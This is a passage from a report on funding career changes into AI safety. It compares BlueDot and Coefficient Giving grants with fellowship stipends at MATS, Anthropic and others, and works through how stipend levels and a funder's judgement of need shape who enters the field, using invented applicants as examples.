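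A grantee can limit the damage by planning as if the grant won't be renewed. Joanna would start applying for jobs and fellowships at least three or four months before her grant ends, before she knows whether the funder will renew it. The applications would take time away from studying, so unreliable funding would set her back even if the grant were renewed.

### From application to final report at BlueDot

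In March 2026, BlueDot was still designing its grants for career changers. BlueDot's *The Bridge* described them as selective awards for people with a strong track record who were ready to leave their careers. By 18 November, BlueDot had awarded 84 Career Transition Grants worth $5.3 million, nearly four-fifths of what Open Philanthropy had given individuals for career development over three years. Both totals include biosecurity. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, also funds BlueDot, so the growth may not reflect a new source of money for the field.

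BlueDot's grants generally range from $20,000 to $200,000, and it agrees the amount and length with each person. The average grant was about $63,000, which would support Joanna for 21 months, considerably longer than her move should take. Many recipients probably have higher living costs than she does, or receive more than they need to cover them.

Applying takes about 45 minutes if the material is ready. BlueDot asks for evidence and samples of recent work, a simple budget and a theory of change (an explanation of how the work could eventually reduce the risk of catastrophe). People without AI safety work can submit comparable work from another field, so Joanna could use software she had built. Applicants also propose milestones, including decision points. Joanna might plan to reproduce a published experiment by the end of the second month and then decide whether to continue with research.

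BlueDot's staff first check that the applicant has applied to the right programme. They send requests below $20,000 to a scheme for smaller grants, and requests to start an organisation usually fit better in a third scheme. If an application looks promising, they may read a work sample, ask a follow-up question, consult an expert or contact a reference. They then interview selected applicants about anything still unclear. They want to know what the money would change, but applicants need not show that the move would be impossible without it. The decision takes about two weeks.

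Grantees need to work out how much tax they owe before spending the money. BlueDot is British and does not issue the forms that American employers and clients use to report payments. It advises recipients to consult someone qualified in their own country. If Joanna received $30,000 and owed 20% of it in tax, the grant would last her eight months instead of ten.

Grantees must work full-time on the transition. Every week they send a short update on what they produced, what they learned and whether they are meeting their milestones. They also have regular conversations with someone at BlueDot, which can lead them to change the plan, narrow it or stop. This gives a person who studies alone some of the supervision a fellowship would provide, though the adviser may not be a researcher in their subject.

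Grantees who find a full-time job return whatever is left. If Joanna had $30,000 for ten months and started a job after four, she would return $18,000, which BlueDot could use to support someone else for six months. The rule makes grants cheaper than the amounts awarded suggest, but it also leaves Joanna without that money to fall back on when she starts a job that may not work out.

At the end of the grant, each recipient writes a short report on what they produced, what they learned, how their plans changed and what they will do next. BlueDot may contact them later to improve its future decisions.

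In the simpler April version of the scheme, BlueDot asked for a proposal of one or two pages and limited eligibility to people in its own network, such as those who had taken or taught its courses. It held a longer conversation with each grantee every three months. BlueDot intended the grant for learning skills, exploring options and meeting people, and warned applicants against planning "six months alone with a laptop".

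By November, applicants no longer needed any connection to BlueDot, but they had to supply work samples and milestones. The first use BlueDot listed for the grants was producing research or another substantial piece of work. These changes opened the grants to experienced professionals who had never heard of BlueDot's courses, but a former student with a good idea and little work to show may have had a better chance in April.

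BlueDot cannot fund people in the countries on its excluded list, however able they are. The field probably loses more candidates from India than from any other excluded country, because India has so many software engineers.

### Smaller grants and grants for degrees

BlueDot's smaller grants initially covered expenses and typically excluded payment for a participant's own time. *We've given out $50,000 in rapid grants* reports that the first 77 grants averaged about $650 each and mostly paid for computing. BlueDot then raised the maximum to $10,000. Under BlueDot's *Rapid Grants*, the maximum is now $20,000 and recipients can spend the money on living costs.

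By 23 November 2026, BlueDot had made 1,359 of these grants, worth $4.3 million in total. The average was about $3,200, or one month of Joanna's spending. Applying takes about 15 minutes, and a decision takes about five days. BlueDot pays the whole sum at once. The grantee then needs written approval for any major change and must send a report within 60 days of finishing. Applicants who are already active in BlueDot's courses or the wider AI safety community are more likely to succeed.

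For someone who still has a job, a small grant may be the better first step. Joanna could ask her employer for a month of unpaid leave and use a $3,000 grant to finish a project. She could then show that project when applying for a larger grant, while still employed. If the project went badly, she would have lost a month's salary but could go back to her job.

Coefficient Giving is slower but accepts a wider range of plans. BlueDot generally refuses to pay for a master's degree or a PhD because it thinks most people have a more direct route. Coefficient Giving pays for both, as well as for law school, public policy degrees and unpaid internships. This matters most in government, where some posts require a degree.

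Since September 2025, Coefficient Giving has cut the word limits for its application's proposal and personal statement from 500 words each to 250. Applicants also send a budget, a CV and any university transcripts, and some have a brief video interview. Grantees must now report other income during the grant. Coefficient Giving has also dropped journalism school from its examples of what it might fund, though it says the list is not exhaustive.

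The two funders began assessing Coefficient Giving's applications together in May 2026, though Coefficient Giving still made the final decisions. This may have helped with the shortage of grantmakers, but it also meant that someone who applied to both might not get two independent opinions, so one assessor's mistake could count against them twice.

The table compares these programmes with the two older ones.

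| Programme | Amount | Length | Permitted uses | Decision time | Main obligations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI retraining project, 2018 | Shares of $150,000 | 3–6 months | Technical retraining | No formal process | Full-time retraining |
| Long-Term Future Fund, now closing | $1,000–$500,000, sometimes more | Depended on the plan | Study, research, travel, projects | Median of 29 days in 2022–23 | Usually full-time work |
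| Coefficient Giving career funding | No published range | From about three months to a full degree | Study, degrees, internships, exploring careers | Aims for six weeks | Report other income |
| BlueDot Career Transition Grants | $20,000–$200,000 | Agreed with each grantee | Research, learning, testing or making a career move | About two weeks | Full-time work, weekly updates, final report, return of unspent money on finding a full-time job |
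| BlueDot Rapid Grants | Up to $20,000 | Depends on the plan | Living costs, computing, travel, events | About five days | Approval for major changes, report within 60 days |

### Room and board instead of cash

A funder can also provide what a grantee would otherwise buy. CEEALAR, a British charity for people working on effective altruism projects, has offered grants of free accommodation, food and a stipend. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do as much good as possible, and many early AI safety funders came out of it.

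Free housing would extend Joanna's runway from six months to just over eleven, even without a stipend. If she also saved $400 a month on food, it would reach fifteen. But if her lease meant she had to keep paying for her flat, she would save only the $400, and her runway would be just under seven months. The free housing would be worth even less to someone whose partner and children could not come.

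A room in a cheap town may cost the charity much less than a grantee's rent in a large city, and another person can use it afterwards. Residents also meet others trying to make a similar move, which someone studying alone at home has to arrange for themselves. But support in kind is harder to sustain during a funding crisis. A resident whose host closes loses their housing and income at the same time, while someone whose cash grant ends early can stay in their home for as long as they can pay for it.

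Some funders combine cash with support in kind. Bryce Cai's grant from Coefficient Giving covered a week-long visit to Constellation as well as his living expenses. A visit like that costs far less than months of rent and may be more useful to someone who has savings but knows nobody in the field.

Charity law can restrict what a resident works on. After GPT-4 was released in 2023, CEEALAR invited applications from people who wanted to campaign for a worldwide halt to developing artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could do most of what people can. They could organise petitions, protests or advertisements, or draft regulations, but because CEEALAR is a charity, they could not single out a political party or politician for criticism. CEEALAR also reserved the right to withdraw funding from anyone who worked outside its charitable purposes or risked damaging its reputation. BlueDot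 similarly forbids using Rapid Grants for party-political campaigning. Someone who wants to enter policy by working for a candidate would need other funding.

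## Fellowships that pay a stipend

Unlike a career grant, a fellowship comes with a mentor and peers, but the programme decides when the work starts and usually where it happens.

### What comes with the stipend

Fellows at MATS can expect to meet their mentor for at least an hour a week and to exchange messages in between, according to MATS's *Frequently asked questions*. Most also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who follows the project, helps when it gets stuck and assists with grant applications.

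After the winter 2023–24 programme, MATS asked fellows how large a grant they would have valued as much as ten weeks of meetings with their research manager. The median answer was $1,000, compared with a stipend of $12,000 for the same ten weeks. In the previous cohort, one fellow had valued similar coaching at $40,000 and confirmed the figure. A few fellows seem to value this help far more than most do.

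Alumni put more weight on their mentors and on one another. In 2024, MATS heard from 72 alumni of its first four programmes. Of these, 72% said mentorship was the most valuable part of the programme or a significant part of its value, and 82% said the same of the other fellows. Nearly two-thirds had met someone they later did research with. One described independent research as gruelling and lonely, and said these connections had made a world of difference.

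Technical fellows also need computing power, which can cost more than their living expenses. For its Winter 2027 programme, MATS offers up to $16,000 a month for computing on technical projects, two and a half times the stipend. Someone with a $30,000 career grant could pay for less than two months at that rate, even if they spent all of it on computing. Policy projects need less computing, and their limit is $8,000 a month.

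A mentor can also recommend a fellow to employers, including the mentor's own company if it is hiring. Anthropic reports that more than 35% of its past fellows joined the company to work full-time on safety, so its programme partly serves as a long job trial.

### Fixed dates and full-time work

Applications for MATS Winter 2027 closed on 6 September 2026, nineteen weeks before the programme starts on 19 January. OpenAI's first safety fellowship had almost the same gap, with a deadline of 3 May and a start on 14 September (OpenAI, 2026). If Joanna resigned on the day of the deadline, she would use up more than four of her six months of savings waiting. If she resigned and studied for four months before applying, as she had planned, she would run out of money before the fellowship began. As with a grant, she would be safer applying while she still has her job.

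MATS expects fellows to work 40 hours a week. It sometimes accepts 20 from exceptionally strong candidates who have other serious commitments, and reduces their stipend in proportion. It prefers fellows to come to Berkeley or London, though some mentors will supervise remotely, especially when a fellow has a family to look after.

Immigration rules affect the choice of programme too. In January 2026, Anthropic required fellows to live in the US, the UK or Canada with permission to work there, and did not sponsor visas. MATS provides J-1 visas, which admit people to the US for educational exchanges, but cannot help with British visas. An engineer in India, where BlueDot cannot send grants, might therefore be able to join MATS in Berkeley but not Anthropic's fellowship.

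Fellows have less freedom than grantees to choose what they work on. At Anthropic, mentors pitch projects, and fellows choose one and shape it with the mentor. About a quarter of the MATS fellows in summer 2023 said they had complete control over their research direction, another quarter were given a project or picked one from a list, and the rest were in between. This arrangement suits people who want to find out whether they are good at a particular kind of research. Someone who cannot yet choose between research and policy may learn more by trying both for a few months.

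### Current stipends

The terms differ widely, even between programmes in the same city. Constellation runs the Astra fellowship at its research centre in Berkeley and pays fellows $8,400 a month. Its *Astra Fellowship* gives the length as five months. Pivotal Research, in London, sets its stipend for the whole programme rather than by the month. Rates change from one cohort to the next, so the table states which cohort each rate applies to.

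| Programme | Stipend | Length | Place | Other support | Cohort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS | $1,600 a week | 12 weeks | Berkeley or London, sometimes remote | Housing, travel, weekday lunch and dinner, computing | January–April 2027 |
| Anthropic Fellows Program | $3,850 a week in the US | 4 months | Berkeley, London, or remote in the US, UK or Canada | About $15,000 a month for computing | Starting May and July 2026 |
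| OpenAI Safety Fellowship | Monthly, amount not in the announcement | Nearly 5 months | Berkeley or remote | Computing, desk in Berkeley | September 2026–February 2027 |
| Constellation's Astra | $8,400 a month | 5 months | Berkeley | About $15,000 a month for computing on empirical research, help with visas | Applications due May 2026 |
| Pivotal Research | £6,000–£8,000 in total | 9 weeks | London | Meals, help with accommodation and computing | February–April 2026 |

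These fellowships are mainly research programmes. MATS, Pivotal and ERA, a British fellowship, also take people who work on governance. About two-thirds of ERA's projects in 2024 were due to be on governance. People who want to enter policy can also apply to GovAI, a research institute for AI governance, or to Horizon.

Anthropic's stipend is equivalent to $200,000 a year, about 2.4 times MATS's. MATS's free housing and meals narrow the gap, but they would have to be worth $2,250 a week to close it. Anthropic pays fellows in Britain £2,310 a week, about a fifth less than their American colleagues at an exchange rate of $1.35 to the pound. In its latest call, Anthropic refers applicants to its job advertisement for the current stipend, so the January 2027 cohort may receive a different amount.

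The difference in pay affects who can afford to take part. MATS's stipend averages about $6,900 a month, or $5,500 after tax at 20%. That is plenty for Joanna, who spends $3,000. A parent who spends $6,000 a month to support a family would fall about $500 short each month, even with a free room in Berkeley, but could live comfortably on what Anthropic pays. Anthropic originally designed its programme to help mid-career technical professionals move into safety research, many of whom have costs like these.

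Anthropic planned to take only 10 to 15 people in its first cohort, for six months. It has since shortened the fellowship to four months, and more than 200 people have taken part since early 2025. MATS took 120 people in summer 2026 alone. Most newcomers on a stipend will therefore have to live on an amount closer to MATS's rate than Anthropic's.

### How MATS cut its stipend

MATS has published more than any other programme about how it chose its stipend. In summer 2023, its fellows received $40 an hour for eight weeks. MATS then asked alumni for the lowest stipend at which they would still have taken part.

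On average, alumni would have come for $2,160 a month, or $13.50 an hour. Thirty-five percent would have come for nothing, and the others averaged $3,486 a month. Those two figures imply an overall average of $2,266 rather than $2,160, but the difference is too small to affect the decision.

For winter 2023–24, MATS and AI Safety Support, the charity that paid the stipends, settled on $30 an hour, or $4,800 a month. This rate would have satisfied 85% of the alumni. It was more than double the average reservation stipend and more than comparable academic programmes paid. MATS estimated that the saving allowed it to accept about 18 more people than at the old rate. Constellation chose the same rate for its programmes that winter.

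MATS was right not to set its stipend at $2,160 a month, the average of the lowest amounts people would accept. At that level, it would have lost everyone who needed more. The 35% who would have come for nothing lower the average, but they don't make the others any cheaper to recruit. It is more useful to know what share of suitable people would accept a given stipend, which the 85% figure is meant to estimate.

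In MATS's later survey, 30% of the 72 alumni who responded said they would have come without a stipend. This is close to the earlier 35%, but adds little independent support because many of the same people could have answered both times. With so few respondents, the true share could easily be ten points higher or lower. Only 46% of the alumni MATS asked responded, and people who struggled financially after the programme and left the field may have been less likely to reply.

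The two reports give different stipends for fellows in summer 2023. The earlier one gives $40 an hour, or $6,400 a month, while the later one gives $4,800 a month, which is $30 an hour for a 40-hour week. The earlier figure is probably right, because MATS recorded it soon after the programme and explained at length why it then reduced the rate. The later report may have used the winter rate by mistake.

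### Who was missing from the survey

MATS acknowledged that its survey suffered from survivorship bias, because anyone who found the stipend too low would never have become an alumnus. How much this bias matters depends on whether a programme is considering lowering or raising its stipend.

Suppose 100 people are suitable for a fellowship. Sixty would come for $4,800 a month or less, another 11 need up to $6,400, and the remaining 29 need more. If the programme pays $6,400, 71 people come. In a survey of those 71, 60 of them, or 85%, say they would have accepted $4,800. Because the survey covers only people who came, the result would be the same if 290 people had stayed away instead of 29.

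People who didn't come for $6,400 don't affect the decision to cut the stipend, since they wouldn't come for $4,800 either. The survey is therefore better evidence for MATS's decision than the bias might suggest, but it doesn't show how many people a higher stipend would attract. The 85% is also a share only of those who came. In this example, 60% of all suitable people would accept $4,800.

Fifteen percent of alumni would not have been satisfied with the lower rate. MATS did not report who they were, but if they were mostly experienced people with families to support, the cut would have mainly affected the candidates employers find hardest to recruit.

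Hindsight may also have lowered the stipends that alumni said they would have accepted. Alumni knew that the programme had gone well for them, while an applicant has to decide without knowing what the mentor will be like or whether the project will work. Alumni may also name a low figure out of gratitude, since their answer doesn't affect what they are paid. The Teach For America experiment avoided this problem by changing real offers and observing who took the job.

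When MATS asked some alumni why their figures were so low, they mentioned savings, other funding and jobs they could return to. Some had also expected to earn little while they moved into AI safety. Willingness to come unpaid depends partly on wealth, so the survey cannot justify low stipends for people without such support.

MATS provided free housing, an office and food, so even an unpaid place was worth a good deal of money. Joanna could have given up her flat and lived there on about $1,200 a month. She might need $3,000 a month from a fellowship that provided only a mentor, so a programme without housing should not copy MATS's figures.

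After MATS cut its stipend, its number of applicants fell 7%, from 461 for summer 2023 to 429 for the following winter. The share of fellows who were students rose from about a third to almost half, even though students are usually freer in summer. The lower stipend may have put off people with jobs. But the mentors and subjects also changed, and with only about 60 fellows in each cohort, the rise in the student share could be chance.

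MATS heard of one person who would have applied if the stipend had been higher. This case is little help in estimating how many others there were, because people who decide not to apply rarely explain why. MATS expected that any stipend it could afford would put somebody off.

A low stipend can discourage even people who do not need the money. One MATS alumnus who would have come without pay took the stipend as a sign that the programme was serious and expected serious people, not only new graduates with nothing else to do. An experienced engineer who knows nobody in AI safety has few other ways to judge a fellowship, so the amount may affect whether they apply.

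Programmes could learn more by surveying people who turn down a place or abandon an application. They could also copy Teach For America and offer randomly chosen candidates an extra $2,000 before they decide whether to join. This experiment would still miss people who never apply, but it would show how a higher stipend affects real decisions.

### Higher pay or more places

With a fixed budget, the number of places is:

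places = budget / (stipend + other costs per fellow)

The saving from a lower stipend therefore depends on the other costs of each place. In winter 2023–24, MATS paid each fellow $30 an hour for ten weeks, or $12,000, compared with $16,000 at the old rate of $40. If stipends had been the only expense, the money for 63 fellows would have paid for 47 at the old rate, 16 fewer. MATS also paid 24 people for a preliminary month of training, and including the saving on their stipends raises the difference to 18.

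MATS's estimate therefore seems to count stipends alone. If housing, meals, an office and staff cost another $20,000 per fellow, the same total budget would have paid for 56 people at the old rate, and the cut would have added only seven. AI Safety Support paid the stipends separately, so the larger figure could still be right if MATS had spare money for the other costs. But MATS was short of money overall that winter.

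MATS has since reversed the cut. For summer 2026, it paid $15,000 over twelve weeks, or $31.25 an hour. For autumn, it announced a ten-week programme at about the same rate, $5,000 a month. The Winter 2027 stipend is $19,200 over twelve weeks, an increase of 28% that brings the hourly rate back to $40, though $40 buys less than it did in 2023. MATS does not explain the increase in its call for applicants, but the higher stipends at Anthropic and Constellation may have contributed.

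Suppose a programme with a budget of $6.6 million takes 120 fellows, pays each a $15,000 stipend, and spends another $40,000 per fellow on housing, staff and computing. If it raises the stipend by 28%, to $19,200, the same budget funds 111 fellows, which is only 7.5% fewer.

The programme would presumably drop the applicants it ranked lowest. If each of those nine would have contributed half as much as the average fellow, the programme loses the equivalent of four and a half average fellows. The higher stipend makes up for this if it attracts three people who each contribute twice the average and replace three more fellows who would have contributed half the average. If it attracts nobody new, the extra money goes to people who would have come anyway.

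A programme cannot know which applicants would have contributed half as much as average. In earlier MATS cohorts, applications explained only part of the variation in mentors' later ratings of fellows. The nine people who miss out may well include someone excellent, which strengthens the case for more places. But a programme cannot discover excellent people who never apply.

If a programme has only 120 places because it cannot find more good mentors, cutting the stipend would save money but not add fellows. Raising the stipend for all 120 from $15,000 to $19,200 would cost $504,000, about as much as eight of BlueDot's average career transition grants. The funder then has to compare paying fellows more with funding eight more people to study full-time, and no study has measured the effect of either.

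As in the Teach For America experiment, giving extra money only to those who need it would cost less than a general increase. A fellowship with 120 places that gave a tenth of its fellows an extra $10,000 each would spend $120,000, less than a quarter of the cost of the general increase. It would have to advertise this money clearly before the deadline, or the people who needed it would not know to apply.

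To base payments on need, staff would have to ask about debts, dependants and savings, and some applicants would exaggerate. Fellows who do the same work would also receive different amounts, which could cause resentment. But a programme could limit its questions to expenses that are easy to document, such as childcare or a rent contract that the fellow cannot end.

### When the stipend stops

Fellows' stipends often end before they have found a job. More MATS fellows named funding as an obstacle to their careers at the end of the winter 2023–24 programme than at the start. The only obstacle they named more often was a thin publication record. The increase did not surprise MATS, because the fellows had just received a stipend when they first answered and so were not thinking about money.

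How much a fellow can save depends heavily on the stipend rate and their rent. If Joanna takes a place in MATS's Winter 2027 programme and pays 20% tax, she has $15,360 to live on over twelve weeks. If she keeps her flat and spends as usual, she saves about $7,100, enough to live on for a little over two months. If she gives up the flat, she saves about $10,900, enough for more than three and a half months. At the summer 2026 rate, she would have saved $3,700 while keeping the flat.

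In the earlier example, Joanna needed three months to find a job after her fellowship and had no savings to cover them. On the current stipend, she could save enough for those months if she gave up her flat, and nearly enough if she kept it. For someone like her, the main benefit of a higher stipend may come after the programme ends. Anthropic's much higher stipend, for example, would leave her with enough to live on for about a year if she lived at home and paid a quarter of it in tax.

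MATS also offers an extension, in which fellows continue their research with less supervision. Those who get one after Winter 2027 will receive $7,680 a month for 6 to 12 months, or about $46,000 to $92,000 in total. That is in the same range as a career transition grant from BlueDot, but MATS fellows also keep a mentor and a computing budget, and MATS covers their housing.

Fellows used to find much of this money themselves. In winter 2023–24, 42 applied to the Long-Term Future Fund to pay for their extension, and 30 succeeded. Five others already had grants they could use. MATS treated outside funding as evidence of good research when it decided whom to extend, so fellows the fund rejected were less likely to get an extension. MATS now arranges the funding, so fellows can extend without submitting a second application or risking delays like those the fund's applicants faced in 2023.

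MATS says that more than 80% of fellows who apply for an extension get one. In winter 2023–24, 50 of the 63 fellows applied. If the same share applied from a cohort of 120 and 80% of them succeeded, about 44 fellows would leave without an extension. Some would have jobs or degrees to go to, but others would need to support themselves while they searched.

A fellow needs a strong project and their mentor's endorsement to get an extension. This makes sense for research, but it leaves out people who have found that research does not suit them. Some of them might do well in policy or in running an organisation, and they need time to look for that work just as much as fellows who stay in research. A small payment for two or three months after the fellowship, for anyone without a job or an extension, would help them more than another research project. Paying 44 people $6,000 each would cost $264,000.

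The Winter 2027 programme ends on 10 April, but MATS lists its extension as starting in December. That date is probably left over from the autumn programme, since an eight-month break would defeat the purpose of an extension. In winter 2023–24, the break lasted a little over two weeks. Successful fellows may want to confirm the start date.

Another way to cover the gap is to move to a second fellowship, but the dates rarely fit. Someone who finished at Pivotal on 10 April 2026 and wanted to continue at OpenAI had about three weeks to apply, then had to wait until 14 September to start. Living on $3,000 a month for those five months would cost more than $15,000, which is more than Pivotal's highest stipend. Anthropic had cohorts starting in May and July, but its deadline for both was 12 January, four weeks before Pivotal's programme began.

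People who plan to take two fellowships therefore have to apply for the second before they have any results from the first. The first then helps their application much less, because they cannot include the finished work or a considered reference from the mentor. Rolling applications and more frequent programmes would help. MATS now runs three programmes a year, so someone who misses a deadline by a few weeks has a shorter wait for the next one.

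A series of short grants can wear people out even when each one is paid on time. One respondent to MATS's 2024 survey had spent years applying for AI safety jobs that fitted their constraints. They had also tried working on short grants but found it too stressful to continue.

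## Choosing whom to pay when applicants are undecided

Funders want to pay people who will do good work in AI safety and who would not enter the field without the money. It can be hard to find applicants who meet both conditions. Someone with papers, savings and contacts is easy to judge but may well enter the field anyway, while someone whose plans depend entirely on a grant may have little besides those plans for funders to judge.

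Three invented applicants illustrate the problem. Helen is an engineer who earns $250,000 a year, has $200,000 in savings and wants $60,000 to spend a year moving into AI safety. Omar has just graduated with $40,000 of debt and almost no savings, and wants $25,000 for ten months. Ruth already spends half her week on independent AI safety research and half teaching. She wants $18,000 to replace a year's teaching pay.

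For Helen and Omar, the expected gain from a grant is:

gain = (chance of entering with the grant − chance without it) × value of their work if they enter

Suppose Helen's career in the field would be worth ten years of an average researcher's work and Omar's four. Ruth is already in the field and produces 1.5 times as much as the average researcher, so an extra half-year of her time is worth 0.75 years by the same measure.

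| Applicant | Without the grant | With the grant | Expected gain | Gain per $10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helen | 70% chance of entering | 80% chance of entering | 1.0 | 0.17 |
| Omar | 10% chance of entering | 35% chance of entering | 1.0 | 0.40 |
| Ruth | Half-time research | Full-time research for a year | 0.75 | 0.42 |

Helen would be the most valuable recruit, but her grant is the worst use of the money. If her chance of entering without it were 40% instead of 70%, her grant would be the best of the three, with a gain of 0.67 per $10,000. A funder can estimate the value of her work from her CV, but only Helen has much idea whether she would enter without the grant, and she has a reason to understate that chance.

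### Two published rules

Coefficient Giving looks for applicants who cannot otherwise find enough funding, or whose existing funding significantly restricts them, for example by limiting their research topic or requiring them to teach. It may turn down promising people who have equivalent support elsewhere. BlueDot asks what its grant would change about an applicant's move into AI safety, and accepts a difference in the move's likelihood, timing, focus, ambition or quality. Applicants who could make the move without the grant can therefore still qualify.

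Coefficient Giving's published rule doesn't specify whether personal savings count as other funding. If they do, Helen doesn't qualify, because her savings would last forty months at her current spending of $5,000 a month. But in *AI Governance Talent Profiles We'd Like to See*, Hazell (2023) encouraged chip engineers from companies such as Nvidia, security specialists from large technology companies and people with more than ten years' experience to apply to the same programme. Many of them must have substantial savings, so the programme probably doesn't exclude people just for having savings. If Helen said her savings were for her children's education, the staff would have no good way to check.

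Under BlueDot's rule, Helen can admit that she would probably move anyway, but a year later. She would have to give up all her paid work and show that she had already taken some steps towards AI safety, though her savings would matter much less.

Omar easily meets Coefficient Giving's test of need. He must also show that he has thought critically about his plan, including how his intended career could reduce the risk of catastrophe. BlueDot would want evidence that he can carry it out, and a good university project might be enough. He may do better to ask BlueDot for a smaller Rapid Grant, since $20,000 would cover eight months of his living costs.

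Ruth's teaching is close to one of the restrictions Coefficient Giving lists, although it is separate from her research. If another funder already paid her to do research full-time without conditions, Coefficient Giving might turn her down. Coefficient Giving's second grant to Cecil Abungu, the constitutional lawyer, supported a PhD at Cambridge after he had moved into AI governance. He said that without the grant he would probably have had to do other work to pay for the degree. Ruth would also have a good case at BlueDot, because she can point to published research and explain what she would do with more time.

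Coefficient Giving's rule gives applicants a reason to understate their other options, or to put off looking for other money until they have an answer. BlueDot's rule makes it easier to be honest, but nearly everyone can describe some way in which money would improve their plans, so BlueDot could spend a lot on people like Helen without bringing many more of them into the field.

A funder could ask all applicants to describe, with dates and a budget, what they would do over the next year if it rejected them. If Helen said she already planned to resign in March, the funder could offer her a smaller grant to leave earlier. If $15,000 had the same effect on her decision as $60,000, the gain per $10,000 would rise from 0.17 to 0.67.

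Coefficient Giving sets no minimum or maximum on how many grants it makes and intends to fund every application that meets its standard, so it does not have to use need to ration a fixed number of grants. Helen's application would not directly displace Omar's, although both would take up the same staff's time.

### How undecided an applicant can be

Coefficient Giving lists exploration periods among the things it supports, and it accepts plans that may be unlikely to work out. Applicants still need to describe the careers that might open up and how entering them could help.

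BlueDot's position changed during 2026. It first had in mind people who were ready to commit fully, but by April it was asking applicants what they were most uncertain about and how they would use the grant to find out. Under its current rules, applicants can still be unsure how to contribute, but they need a serious hypothesis, a way to test it and a plan that could produce useful work or information even if the original path failed.

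Joanna, the software engineer with six months of savings, would come closer to meeting that standard if she presented her plan to reproduce a published experiment in two months as a test of whether she is suited to interpretability research. Saying she wanted to explore AI safety would not be enough. If she could not reproduce the experiment, or disliked the work, she would spend the next month on a policy project. Either result would help her choose, and the attempt would leave some code that other people could use.

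BlueDot's larger grants require recipients to work full-time on their transition, which makes them harder to use for someone who is unsure about leaving their job. Its Rapid Grants can pay for time to explore before that commitment. According to BlueDot's *Grants*, applicants to any of its schemes don't need a fixed career plan. Coefficient Giving has also supported part-time study, so it may suit someone who wants to keep a job or continue a degree while deciding.

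Neither funder has a published programme for people who doubt that AI poses a catastrophic risk. Coefficient Giving is particularly interested in applicants who have engaged deeply with questions about catastrophic risk. A sceptic may have done that, but would struggle to explain sincerely how a new career would reduce a danger they did not believe in. The Long-Term Future Fund did not require all grantees to share its goals, but it expected people seeking career support to show a strong interest in a priority area. The closest precedent is still Buck Shlegeris's remark that MIRI might make an exception for someone who wanted a few months to engage with the arguments.

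Most sceptics can read those arguments without a grant, but it might still be worth paying an economist or a chip engineer whose expertise bears on a disputed point. A funder could commission a written assessment for a fee that didn't depend on its conclusion. The sceptic would then have no financial reason to claim to have been persuaded, and the field would get a useful criticism if they remained unconvinced.

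### Work samples and milestones

Past work is usually the best evidence a funder can get. A piece of research or software shows more about an applicant's ability than a statement of enthusiasm, and an interviewer can ask how they made it. But work samples favour people with spare time and careers that produce public work. Hazell wanted national security experts and chip engineers to apply, but a security expert may have written excellent reports that nobody outside the government can read, and a chip engineer's best designs may belong to an employer.

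References can partly make up for a lack of work to show. A former manager could confirm that an applicant had led a difficult project without revealing its contents. This helps people with long careers more than it helps parents and carers who have had no time to build anything. A small paid task would be a fairer test for them than a finished project.

Milestones commit a grantee to finding something out by a set date. They also make stopping easier, because Joanna can decide in advance what result would persuade her to try something else. But they exclude some people whose work is hard to schedule. A theorist may spend three months on a problem before seeing whether an idea works, and a policy applicant cannot control when a ministry advertises a post.

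Strict milestones can also push people towards low-risk projects. Bryce Cai would have had to turn down his internship at SecureBio if Coefficient Giving had held him to his original study plan. A better condition would have required him to explain why the internship was more useful than the plan. BlueDot talks regularly with its grantees, which gives them a chance to explain changes like this.

### Short first grants

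A short first grant lets a funder see a person's work before paying for more. A guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund told someone considering a career change that the fund was often keen to pay people for about six months to try alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), and could continue to support those who did well.

Suppose 20 people apply to a funder, each needing $3,000 a month, and five of them would become good researchers. Paying all 20 would cost $720,000 for a year or $240,000 for four months. If the funder pays for four months and then correctly judges 80% of the suitable grantees and 80% of the unsuitable ones, it renews the grants of four of the five good researchers and three of the other 15 people. Supporting those seven for another eight months costs $168,000, so the total is $408,000. The $312,000 saved would pay for 26 more four-month trials.

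The funder also loses one good researcher, perhaps someone who started slowly. Others will never apply, because they cannot leave a secure job or give up a lease for four months of guaranteed income. Helen can take that risk because she has savings to use if the funder does not renew her grant, but someone with the same salary, two children and no savings cannot.

The timing of renewals also makes the judgement harder. If a decision takes six weeks, a grantee with four months of funding has to apply for renewal after about eleven weeks to avoid a gap. The funder then has only those weeks of work to judge, some of it done while the grantee was still choosing a direction.

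BlueDot has made about 16 Rapid Grants for every Career Transition Grant. Small grants could therefore serve as a trial for many people before some apply for larger ones, although many Rapid Grants pay for events, computing or travel. People already active in the AI safety community have an advantage, so outsiders may find even a small grant hard to get.

### Paying less than industry

The Long-Term Future Fund commonly aimed to pay grantees about 70% of what they could earn for similar work in industry. The guest manager said the discount was basically there to keep out people who would take grants without seriously intending to do the work. Independent grantees have little supervision, so a grant at full industry pay might attract people who mainly want an easier job.

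The calculation started with what an applicant could earn in industry in the same place. If the request was well above or below 70% of that, the manager considered changing it, and was more likely to lower a high request than to raise a low one. A lower rate left more money for other applicants, but the rate had to be high enough that good researchers would not choose industry instead.

If applied strictly, the norm would give Helen $175,000 for a year, almost three times what she needs, and would give Omar $42,000 if he could earn $60,000 in industry. The guest manager avoided the most extreme results by considering family and living costs. Someone who could earn $300,000 would probably receive less than 70% of that, while someone who could earn $50,000 might receive the full $50,000 or more.

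For some people, a grant of 70% of their salary is effectively a pay cut of more than 30%. Another of the fund's managers thought that self-employed people should receive 20 to 40% more than employees, to cover costs such as health insurance and payroll taxes. On that basis, someone who gives up a $100,000 salary for a $70,000 grant receives the equivalent of a $50,000 to $58,000 salary. People with mortgages or sick relatives may have to refuse such a grant, however committed they are.

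The discount also does little to deter applicants who could not get the industry job. If the fund overestimates their prospects, 70% of the estimated salary may be much more than they could earn. Covering living costs, as Coefficient Giving did for Cai, avoids estimating a salary. But it makes it harder to recruit people with high earnings and fixed expenses, so a funder may need to make exceptions for childcare or a mortgage.

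### Payment and the decision it is meant to free

Payment can influence a decision that a funder wants the applicant to make freely. This became a common worry in effective altruism in 2022, when money was plentiful. A student who was given free travel and paid to promote the movement's priorities had less reason to look for flaws in them. Some people might pretend to agree, and others could talk themselves into agreeing without noticing.

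In *Who Opts In?*, Ambuehl, Ockenfels and Stewart (2022) studied a simpler version of this problem in a laboratory. They offered people €2, €6 or €10 to take a gamble that was equally likely to cost them nothing or €12. Before deciding, people could check a list of solved sums. If most of the answers were right, the gamble would cost nothing, and if most were wrong, it would cost €12. Checking more sums made the outcome clearer but took more effort.

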